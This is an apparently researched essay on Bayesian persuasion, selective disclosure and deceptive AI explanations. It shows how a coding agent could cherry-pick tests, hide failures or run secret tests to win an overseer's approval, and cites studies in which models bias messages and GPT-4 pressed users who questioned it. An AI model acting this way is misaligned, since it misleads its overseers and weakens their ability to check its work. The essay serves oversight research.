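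A high threshold does not benefit the overseer if it only reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose approving a poor program is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one. The overseer should then approve a program only when the probability that it is good is at least 0.9. If each good program rejected counts as a loss of 1, rejecting everything turns away 30 good programs, for a loss of 30. With the sender's test, the overseer approves 3.3 poor programs at a loss of 9 each, which is also 30. The overseer gains only by setting a stricter threshold than these losses justify.

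An overseer who can't do that can still look for more evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that after a report of "guilty", even a little extra information would help the judge, because the judge is so close to indifferent. Similarly, a spot check may be most useful to an overseer just after a favourable report that barely meets the threshold.

### Committing to report the result

The prosecutor can persuade the judge only because of a commitment to report the result, whatever it is. A prosecutor who could see the result and then say anything would always say "guilty," so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who can't make this commitment can't gain more than their prosecutor does, so their result is an upper limit on what a sender can gain from other kinds of communication.

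They argue that the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. The prosecutor may even withhold the result, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify anything the prosecutor says, because a rational judge would then hold silence against the prosecutor. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Schools commit to grading policies, medical researchers register trials before enrolling anyone, and software companies let customers try a limited version.

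An AI system can come close to this in two ways. Its developer can publish the design of a test before running it and promise to publish the result. Or the system can follow a fixed reporting policy. The same model with the same instructions may report on thousands of programs. An overseer can test it on programs of known quality and learn how often it rates a poor program as good. A human prosecutor's habits would be harder to measure this way.

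But a fixed policy is not a commitment if the receiver doesn't know it, and most users of a coding agent don't. The developer can also change the model or its instructions at any time. An agent also usually sees the test results before it writes its report, and nothing requires it to mention them all. For this reason, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that Bayesian persuasion is the wrong model for AI advisers. They prefer *cheap talk*, an older theory about senders who know the truth and can say anything without penalty.

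Eight language models were tested in a simple cheap-talk game. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who guesses the number. The receiver tries to guess correctly, but the model's instructions reward it when the guess is slightly too high, by up to 0.12. Cheap-talk theory predicts vague messages. With a bias of 0.12, a sender can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

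The models were far more informative than that. They mostly stated the number with their bias added on, even when the researchers told them to maximise their own payoff. Anyone who knew the bias could subtract it, as the statistical program that played the receiver learned to do, so the models gained nothing. A receiver who took the messages literally would have guessed too high every time. Some of the models could be vaguer when the researchers told them how many intervals to use. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, while the others almost never did. Neither theory described what the models did without that hint.

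A sender may also keep its promise about one test and run others in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses this case and compares it to drug companies that register some trials but not later ones. Even legal duties to report are weak protection. The paper cites a count in which only 41% of 4,209 trials met the one-year deadline for submitting results to the US Food and Drug Administration.

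One of their examples fits an overseer who can reject a program, release it to a few customers or release it to everyone. The overseer chooses the limited release when the probability that the program is good lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the agent's public test leads the overseer to put that probability at 1/2. The agent can then privately run a second test that shows for certain whether the program is good. If it is, the agent shows the result and gets the full release. If not, the agent says nothing and keeps the limited release. An overseer who suspects this will take the agent's silence as evidence that the program is bad, so the public test becomes less persuasive.

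The original prosecutor doesn't have this problem because secret tests would be pointless. The judge already convicts after a report of "guilty", and after a report of "innocent" there is no guilt left to discover. The problem arises when a report only partly persuades the receiver, and it also requires that the overseer be unsure how many tests the agent could have run. If the overseer knows that the agent had time for exactly three more tests, the agent can run three uninformative ones and show them all, which proves that it is hiding nothing. For a coding agent, a tamper-proof count of test runs would remove much of this doubt.

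*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes settings in which a sender can choose which experiment's outcome to disclose and still get the full payoff without commitment, because the receiver takes that choice into account. This works only if disclosing nothing leads to the action the sender likes least. An overseer who approves by default would not meet this condition.

### Paying an AI to disclose everything

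Alignment writers have discussed using the theory in reverse. An AI does best by disclosing everything if its payoff bends upward in the overseer's belief, so perhaps developers should give it a payoff of that shape. For example, they could reward the AI for the overseer's accuracy, with a payoff of 1 minus the square of the gap between the overseer's probability and the truth. With a prior of 0.3, the AI gets 0.79 on average if it stays silent and 1 if it discloses everything.

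One objection is that such a payoff may be useful only for simple, low-stakes questions, because for other questions somebody would already have to know what the overseer should believe. The accuracy payoff has this weakness, since calculating it requires eventually learning whether the program was good. Critics also ask why developers, who choose the AI's reward, shouldn't simply penalise it for withholding information. But a penalty works only if somebody notices the omission, which is the overseer's original difficulty.

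Other objections concern the theory's assumptions. Bayesian persuasion assumes a truthful sender, and getting an AI to tell the truth may be the harder problem. The theory also requires a list of all the possible states of the world, which is manageable when the question is whether a program passes its tests or whether a share price will rise next week, but hardly so for an open-ended task. Finally, it assumes that the judge reasons by Bayes' rule, and an AI might be able to make the judge depart from it.

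The last objection is the most serious for the threshold calculation above, because the limit of *p*/*t* protects only an overseer who reasons correctly, not one who is swayed by tone or forgets how the sender chose the evidence.

### Language models in the prosecutor's place

Several groups of researchers have had language models play sender and receiver. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has models play the prosecutor and the judge, and also a professor who recommends students to an employer. In the second game, a third of the students are strong, and the employer wants to hire only those. By the formula above, with a threshold of 0.5, the professor should be able to get two thirds of the students hired.

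All the players were language models, and they played in ordinary language. A search procedure repeatedly adjusted their instructions, such as the tone of a letter, to find better strategies. To imitate commitment, Li and colleagues copied the sender's strategy into the receiver's instructions. They also simplified the courtroom, so that the prosecutor selected from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. The models came close to the theoretical solution, usually telling the truth when it helped them and lying part of the time when it didn't. Without the copied strategy, the senders lied about as often. Li and colleagues suggest that reputation may have substituted for commitment, but the result also makes it doubtful that the experiment tested commitment at all. When the same receiver played several rounds and could remember them, the sender settled on lying less.

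In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace advance commitment with the sender's description of its own honesty. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller would call a bad car good. If the buyer believes this and initially gives the car a 50% chance of being good, hearing that it is good should raise that probability to about 56%.

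This worked well on simulated buyers. When the researchers supplied the relevant probabilities and payoffs, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded the buyers in 98% of cases by spelling out the calculation, compared with 58% for a plain message. But nothing held the sender to the rates it announced, so the receivers were relying on another unverified statement. Much of the effect also came from the appearance of mathematics. In a separate test, receivers that knew the theory accepted 80% of offers with correct calculations, 56% with incorrect ones and 75% with irrelevant ones. The evidence from humans is thin. In a blind comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the messages based on the theory 63% of the time, but they were judging the messages rather than making decisions of their own.

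Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far models could shift a simulated receiver's opinion on disputed claims. The receiver, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, rated its opinion on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The persuading model had either one message or three rounds of conversation. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it whenever the receiver's opinion shifted toward the position it argued for.

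| Sender | Average shift, one message | Average shift, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.21 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's effect over three rounds and also increased its effect on receivers it had not trained with. These senders are all well behind the models of late 2026. The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. With one message, the untrained small model moved the receiver Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. The study's forty-five human participants only checked whether the simulated receiver's changes in belief looked reasonable.

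This may not be Bayesian persuasion. If a rational receiver starts with the correct prior, no sender can shift their beliefs in its favour on average. It can still shift their actions, as when the judge convicts more often. If a sender reliably shifts opinions its way across hundreds of claims, the receivers probably underestimate how one-sided its messages are or started with the wrong prior.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such imperfect receivers in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They took trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, split the evidence into items and had language models act as the court. They instructed some models to follow Bayes' rule and others to follow formulas for common human errors, such as overreacting to new evidence or clinging to a first impression.

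Even the models told to follow Bayes' rule didn't follow it completely. The order of the items shouldn't affect the verdict once the court has seen them all, but courts convicted more often when they saw the prosecution's best evidence first. The gap was widest after the first of three rounds, when GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases if the evidence for guilt came first and in 22% if it came last. Most of that early gap is legitimate, since the two courts had seen different evidence by then. A sender that controls the order can still exploit the gap if the court decides before reading to the end, as an overseer with a long report may do.

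Cheng and colleagues then trained small models as prosecutors. Those that had practised on a mixture of receivers shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than those that had practised only on Bayesian ones, even when the audience was GPT-5-mini, a model they hadn't trained against. Knowing the receiver's errors helps a prosecutor persuade. Suppose the judge in the original example counts every piece of evidence twice. The prosecutor could then have the investigation report "guilty" for 65% of innocent defendants and still get a conviction each time. The judge would convict 76% of defendants and be right only 54% of the time, far less often than by ignoring the investigation and acquitting everyone. The trained prosecutors faced only simulated courts. The closest link to human decisions comes from a separate test, where formulas fitted to the verdicts of real Old Bailey judges helped the stronger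 models match those verdicts more often than a description of the judge's character did.

A sender can also influence the receiver's prior before presenting any evidence. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) add this to the theory in *Information Design with Large Language Models* as *framing*, a slogan or choice of words that shifts what the receiver expects, whatever the facts are. They used language models to write slogans for a fictional clothing brand and to predict what customers would believe after reading them. In a preliminary check, they compared two models' predictions about a real brand's advertising with the judgments of 55 people.

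A small change in the judge's prior can greatly change the outcome. If the judge in the original example started at 0.29 instead of 0.3, even a guilty report from the prosecutor's investigation would leave the judge just short of 0.5, and there would be no convictions. If an opening speech raised the judge's prior to 0.4 while the true rate of guilt stayed at 0.3, the prosecutor could report two thirds of the innocent defendants as guilty. The judge would then convict 77% of defendants and reach the right verdict for 53% of all defendants, instead of 70%.

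## What people conclude from evidence that is missing

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to commit to an investigation before knowing the result. Many senders instead see the evidence first and then decide whether to show it. A restaurant that has received its hygiene grade can choose whether to post it, and a coding agent that has run the security tests can choose whether to mention them.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that if receivers are sceptical enough, every sender except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call this argument *unravelling*.

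### Why only the 1s should stay silent

Suppose a sender draws a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender can show the number or say nothing, but can't show a false one. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the truth.

If every sender kept quiet, the receiver would learn nothing from the silence and would guess the average, 3. But a sender with a 4 or a 5 could raise the guess to that number by showing it, so both should disclose.

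A receiver who realises this will expect a silent sender to have a 1, 2 or 3, and will guess 2. A sender with a 3 then does better by showing it. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 should show it too. Only the 1s are left, so the receiver should read silence as a 1. A sender with a 1 gets the same guess whether or not they show it.

Buyers should also assume the worst case that a vague statement allows. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and truthfully says that it contains at least six. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven". This reasoning holds even if no rival seller exposes the omission. It also suggests that a law against lying might be enough, without a law requiring sellers to disclose what they know.

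### What the argument assumes

The receiver must be able to check what the sender shows. A seller can guarantee the number of apples in a box, but not that they will make the buyer happy.

Disclosure must also require almost no expense or effort, including effort by the receiver. Grossman mentions a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. Explaining the contribution in detail might require giving the patient four years of medical training, so the patient can conclude little from the doctor's silence about it. An overseer who isn't a programmer is in much the same position as the patient.

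Finally, the receiver must know that the sender has the evidence. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that full disclosure can fail if it is costly or if the sender might have nothing to disclose.

Suppose we change the numbers game so that half the senders never receive a number and have to stay silent. Senders with 3, 4 or 5 still disclose, but those with 1 or 2 can now hide among the senders who have nothing to show. The receiver's best guess after silence is about 2.6, well above the hiders' average of 1.5. Even if only one sender in five has no number, senders with a 2 do better by staying silent.

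Similarly, if a coding agent doesn't mention security tests, the tests may have failed, or the agent may never have run them.

### Testing the argument in a laboratory

Restaurants often don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, and many universities publicise only the rankings where they did well. This could be because disclosure is costly, or because customers don't think worse of those who stay silent. To separate these explanations, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had people play the numbers game in a laboratory, where disclosure was free and everybody knew the sender had a number.

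The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed from round to round. Senders chose to "report" or "skip". If a sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank space and knew the sender had chosen to leave it blank.

After each round, some participants learned the true number, the receiver's guess and their own payoff, while others learned nothing about the outcome. In the two versions compared here, participants switched randomly between sender and receiver.

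| | No feedback | Feedback after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed a 1 | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who disclosed a 2 | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who disclosed a 3 | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who disclosed a 4 | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who disclosed a 5 | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a silence | 2.28 | 1.90 |

So the unravelling started as predicted and then stalled at 2. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high after a silence. This made silence profitable for a sender with a 2, who could expect a guess of nearly 2.3 by skipping. Senders understood this, and when Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what receivers guessed on average after a silence, their answers were close to the truth. Receivers knew less about senders and greatly underestimated how often they disclosed a 2. Participants kept switching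 roles, so the same people who shrewdly withheld low numbers as senders guessed too high when other senders stayed silent.

Some of the error had causes other than misplaced trust. Without feedback, receivers who saw a 1 still guessed about 1.5 on average. Some may have been confused, and others generous to the sender. Jin and colleagues estimated both effects from the rounds in which senders disclosed their numbers, and found them too small to explain what receivers guessed when senders stayed silent.

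Feedback after each round slowly made receivers' guesses more accurate. In the first 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 0.3 too high after a silence. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50 when the true average was 1.46. Receivers without feedback still guessed about 0.4 too high in those last rounds, and 0.6 too high in a third version where people kept the same role throughout.

It isn't clear that the people with feedback understood why silence was bad news. After 45 rounds they still thought senders disclosed a 2 only 32% of the time, when the true figure was 50%. They may just have learned to guess lower after guessing too high. Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another.

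After the main game, Jin and colleagues showed some participants how often senders in their session had disclosed each number, but those participants guessed no better in the next five rounds. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't help receivers either.

Farina and Leccese tried making the omission easier to notice. In their version, some senders had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither. A receiver who sees only one of the two has an obvious reason to ask why the other is missing, like an investor who hears about a company's sales in New York but not in Boston. Senders expected receivers to notice, and disclosed 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17% when they had only one number. But in both versions, receivers' guesses after a silence stayed close to 3, which is the average of all five numbers and therefore what a literal receiver would guess.

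### When there is no gap to notice

A receiver who sees a blank space can tell that something is missing, but a sender with more evidence than room can fill the space with the best items and leave no blank. Milgrom also analysed this case. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller will show the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown.

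Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this by giving senders genuine but imperfect clues to a hidden state. The sender could show at most one clue in some versions and at most three in others, and had either exactly that many clues, 10 or 50. Both players knew these numbers.

When senders had only enough clues to fill the spaces, they often left out bad ones. Given a larger pool of clues, they rarely needed to leave a space empty and picked good clues instead. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not sceptical enough. Their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for hidden evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. Requiring senders to fill every space would therefore achieve little when the pool is large.

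A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts. They showed their best clues when the state was good but chose not to when it was bad, apparently because they disliked deceiving people. This made senders' messages more informative on average, though a receiver couldn't tell which kind of sender had written a given message.

### Weak evidence that backfires

Even when nothing is visibly missing, a sceptical person can ask whether the evidence is as strong as it should be. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, the jury may conclude that the defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*.

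Barnett and colleagues model it with a speaker who wants to be informative but also wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion:

P_speaker(u | w, w*) ∝ exp{α [ln P_literal(w | u) + β ln P_literal(w* | u)]}

Here *u* is what the speaker shows, *w* is the true state of the world, and *w\** is the conclusion the speaker wants. P_literal is the probability that a literal receiver would give to *w* or *w\** after seeing *u*. The first term in the square brackets rewards evidence that points to the truth, and the second rewards evidence that points to the speaker's preferred conclusion. β is the weight of the second term. When it is zero, the formula becomes the helpful teacher's equation from Shafto and colleagues, where α has the same role. The listener then applies Bayes' rule, using this formula as the selection rule.

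To test the model, Barnett and colleagues invented the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether they average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks. One wins money if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each shows the judge one stick, and the judge knows what each contestant wants. The main results concern the judge's opinion after the first stick, before the other contestant shows one.

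Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is mild evidence for "longer". But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four can't be longer than 6 inches, and the average is almost certainly below 5. The table gives the probability that the average is above 5 inches, assuming the sticks come in whole inches and every length is equally likely. Before the judge sees any stick, that probability is 47%, slightly under half because the average can be exactly 5.

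| Stick shown by the contestant who wants "longer" | Literal receiver | Receiver who assumes it is the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

For the sceptical receiver, only the 9-inch stick helps the contestant's case. An 8-inch stick leaves the probability about where it started, and anything shorter lowers it.

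Barnett and colleagues recruited participants online, and 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. Participants first saw an example set of sticks, measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which one each contestant would show first. They then acted as the judge and gave their opinion on a sliding scale, where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant's side.

Of them, 67% had expected the contestants to lead with their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, a stick just one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average answer was 34.7. The contestant would have done better to show nothing. The rest had expected something less than the strongest stick first, and their average answer after seeing the same weak evidence was 50.1. In an earlier round with 708 people, those who had expected the strongest stick gave a similar average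 answer of 37.5.

The drop to 34.7 is much smaller than the sceptic's drop to 3%. Barnett and colleagues fitted their model to the answers and found that the best value of β was about 2.3, which describes a listener who expects contestants to favour strong evidence but not always to show the strongest.

The experiment didn't change anybody's expectations, so it can't prove that those expectations caused the difference. The two groups might have differed in another way, such as how carefully they thought, although they did about equally well on stricter checks of attention. Everyone also played the contestant before playing the judge, which may have prompted them to think about motives, so fewer people in daily life might ask why a sender hadn't shown something better.

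### Knowing the aim and the alternatives

The same 6-inch stick can justify very different conclusions. If the contestant who wants "longer" chose it as the best of five, there is a 3% chance that the sticks average more than 5 inches. If that contestant could reach only one stick, picked at random, the chance is 54%. If the contestant who wants "shorter" chose it as the best of five, the chance is 100%, because all the sticks must be at least 6 inches long. To draw the right conclusion, the judge has to know what the contestant wanted and what else the contestant could have shown.

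The laboratory receivers knew, for example, that senders earned more from high guesses, that each sender had a number, or that the contestants could see five sticks, but many still weren't sceptical enough. Farina and colleagues told both senders and receivers the size of the pool so that ignorance of it couldn't explain the receivers' mistakes. They point out that outside the laboratory, often only the sender knows the size of the pool.

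An overseer of an AI system often knows neither the system's aim nor the alternatives it had, so overseers seem likely to do worse than these receivers. This is an inference, because the experiments involved people judging other people's choices, and none tested an overseer reading an AI system's report.

A single mildly encouraging test result from a coding agent is very bad news if the agent ran fifty tests and chose the result most likely to win approval, but it can be taken roughly at face value if the agent reports whichever test it ran last. The overseer may be unable to tell which the agent did.

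People may not be able to judge an agent's honesty by the strength of the evidence it shows. Barnett and colleagues consider a listener who must infer a speaker's bias from what the speaker shows. A speaker who anticipates this may hold back the strongest evidence to look neutral. A modest report could therefore come from an honest agent with modest results, or from one that has learned that overseers distrust glowing reports.

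An overseer also can't treat every omission as bad news. In the numbers game only one thing can be missing, whereas a report on a program leaves out thousands of details, most of them unimportant. An overseer who assumed the worst about each would never approve anything. If every report had to cover the same list of items, including the number of tests run and the result of each security test, a blank would stand out, though the overseer would still need some way to check the entries.

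Competition between AI companies may not solve this. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman and Milgrom's argument to AI. It suggests that when products are close substitutes, designers can attract more use with flattery and signs of trustworthiness than with information that makes answers easier to check.

Experience might make overseers more sceptical, as it did the receivers who got feedback, but only where mistakes come to light quickly. Jin and colleagues contrast the crunchiness of a cereal, which customers discover when they eat it, with the fat content of a salad dressing, which they may never learn. Similarly, an overseer will soon find out if an agent didn't mention that a program crashes when it starts, but a security hole that the agent didn't mention could go unnoticed for months. Until it is discovered, the overseer has no reason to become more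 sceptical of the agent's silence.

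## Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An overseer who suspects that an AI system has left something out can ask it to explain its answer. A good explanation gives the overseer something to check, but the system also chooses what to include in it. A language model can usually list many considerations for and against an answer, and it shows a few that support the one it gave.

A model that can write a plausible explanation for one answer can often write one for the opposite answer. Suppose a model can produce a plausible explanation for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A user who thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right should raise that probability only to about 51% after seeing a plausible explanation. To learn much more from the explanation, the user has to check its facts and reasoning.

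### Headlines with honest and deceptive explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, measured how such explanations affect people's beliefs. They registered their analysis in advance and recruited 1,192 people online, who each judged 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw a short explanation. Half of the feedback was wrong, but the researchers told participants about the deception only at the end.

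GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and had it finish the sentence five times for each verdict. They ranked the explanations with software, checked the best ones by hand and dropped those that didn't fit. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation selected from the model's better ones.

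"Deceptive" here means the explanation defended a wrong verdict. For a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland, the deceptive explanation was that Biden had never visited them. Unlike palters, many of these explanations contained plain falsehoods.

The table shows the estimated effects on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
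|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Both together | +1.03 | −2.44 |

Deceptive explanations lowered the accuracy of people's ratings by 14 percentage points compared with their ratings before they saw any feedback. The explanations clearly made things worse, but about 70% of that drop came from the AI's verdict alone, because people were willing to follow an AI that gave no reasons.

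The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones do. Deceptive explanations did change ratings more, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, though this comparison was not part of the registered plan. Danry and colleagues suggest the reason may be that falsehoods are more novel or emotional. It seems at least as likely that wrong explanations have more room to move people's ratings if people start out mostly right. For example, someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

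For trivia, the explanations added no measurable effect. The wrong verdicts alone lowered belief in true statements by 2.57 points and raised belief in false ones by 1.19, which may have left little room for a further effect. The researchers also mislabeled at least one trivia item. They counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, but flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation stated.

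### Logic, knowledge and confidence

Danry and colleagues also looked at whether the explanations were *logically valid*, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. The explanation that Biden had never visited troops in Poland is valid, because the headline would be false if he hadn't. Another headline falsely said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name. This explanation is invalid, because the tour could be real and the headline still false.

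People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching logic could help people resist. The evidence is mixed, since the estimate for true headlines went in the opposite direction, though it was not statistically significant. A deceptive explanation can also easily be valid. The one about Poland does little more than restate the verdict, and a reader trained in logic would find no flaw in it. To see that it was false, that reader would need to know, or look up, where Biden had been.

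People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone resists a tempting first answer, were not clearly better at resisting the AI's wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. People who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts given without explanations, but adding explanations did not widen the gap between them and less trusting people. People answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had already gone along with it.

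People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline made better use of honest verdicts but were no better at resisting wrong ones. When a deceptive explanation came with a false headline, they believed the headline 0.18 points more than others did. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence. But they measured only perceived knowledge, and this small effect is one of many they tested, so it is weak evidence that actual knowledge makes people easier to fool.

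### Trust in right and wrong answers

A later experiment separated people who relied on their own knowledge from people who relied on the explanation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, on subjects from medicine to mathematics. Every question came with an AI's answer and an explanation, and 30 of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

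| Main basis for trust | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

About 65% of the time, people said they relied mainly on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they did, how much they trusted an answer had almost no relation to whether it was right. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones.

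Fan and colleagues say that prior knowledge can reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers, but the table suggests that the difference is small. Knowledge went along with more trust in right answers but hardly any less in wrong ones, and trust in wrong answers was above the middle of the scale in both rows. People also had the least knowledge on hard questions, where they needed it because their trust in wrong answers was about a point higher than on easy ones.

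The study had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much of this trust the explanations caused. It also measured self-reported trust, and someone can rate their trust in an answer 4.5 out of 7 and still check it before acting on it.

### When people change their minds

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants each looked at data on 15 university students, such as grades and unpaid tuition, and predicted who would drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction, which was right 73% of the time, and made a final choice. Some saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had counted for or against the prediction, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written text.

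When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could only partly tell good corrections from bad ones.

Among people who saw written explanations, those who had never used AI switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Those who had used AI switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. But experienced people who saw bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. These are exploratory results from small groups. The comparison between formats is also rough, because the groups that saw written explanations or bar charts took part in a later round than the other two, with a different AI system.

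Many participants barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the option that contradicted the data, and 87% of those who saw it didn't follow it. All of them had already chosen the same answer as the AI. In general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is efficient if both are right, but it means an explanation is least likely to help people catch an error they share with the AI.

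### Consultants who asked for a justification

People could also question the AI instead of just reading its explanation. In a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem got the answer wrong 23% more often than those working without it, and accepted its persuasive reasons at face value, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Working Limitations of Large Language Models*. BCG analysts noted in Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) that even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output.

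*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, examines what happened when consultants challenged GPT-4. The study involved 244 BCG consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). The researchers closely analyzed 72 who tried to check the model's work while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

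Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes three stages in GPT-4's responses to consultants who questioned its recommendation. It first produced more statistics in the recommendation's favour. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The volume of data may matter as much as the rhetoric. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that a flood of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

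Asking for more reasons may not help, as in the earlier example of the coding agent that ran ten tests and showed two passes. Suppose the user asks for more evidence, and the agent shows two more passes. A literal receiver who counts four passes out of four will be 91% sure that the program is good. But if the agent shows four passes whenever it has them, the right figure is about 55%, because a poor program passes at least four of ten tests 83% of the time, so the user should have asked for the failures instead.

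Downes (2026) is unimpressed by the study because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the business case may have no single correct answer, and a student might also defend a recommendation when a professor challenged it. Downes adds that the model was designed to imitate how people respond when someone asks them to validate an answer. The first objection limits what the study can show about current models. The second limits what it can show about errors, because it is hard to say when the model should have given way if the case has no correct answer. Classifying the model's tactics also doesn't show how often they worked.

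The last objection explains the behaviour but doesn't make it harmless. When a consultant asks "are you sure?" to find out whether the recommendation is right, the model may treat the question as a request for more support. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the output. Both steps bring in evidence that the original model didn't choose.

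### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer, and *useful* if it helps the receiver make a better decision. It can have either property without the other.

GPT-3's explanations of headlines were not faithful, even the honest ones. The researchers had set each verdict before GPT-3 explained it, so the explanation couldn't describe how anyone had reached it. An honest explanation could still be useful if it gave the reader a fact to check. In their first round, Spillner and colleagues similarly chose the AI's predictions themselves, then calculated which facts about each student fitted them.

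A faithful explanation can also be useless. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that a formula with 400 inputs gave a score of 0.48 when the cut-off was 0.50. That may be exactly what happened, but it doesn't help a loan officer judge whether the applicant will repay.

What an explanation needs to provide depends on the decision. Someone judging whether a headline is true can rely on a good argument, wherever it came from. But an overseer deciding whether to trust a system with the next thousand cases needs to know how the system works, and an invented argument could hide a flaw. Explanations supplied by the party under audit can make an unfair model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

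### Measuring what an explanation adds

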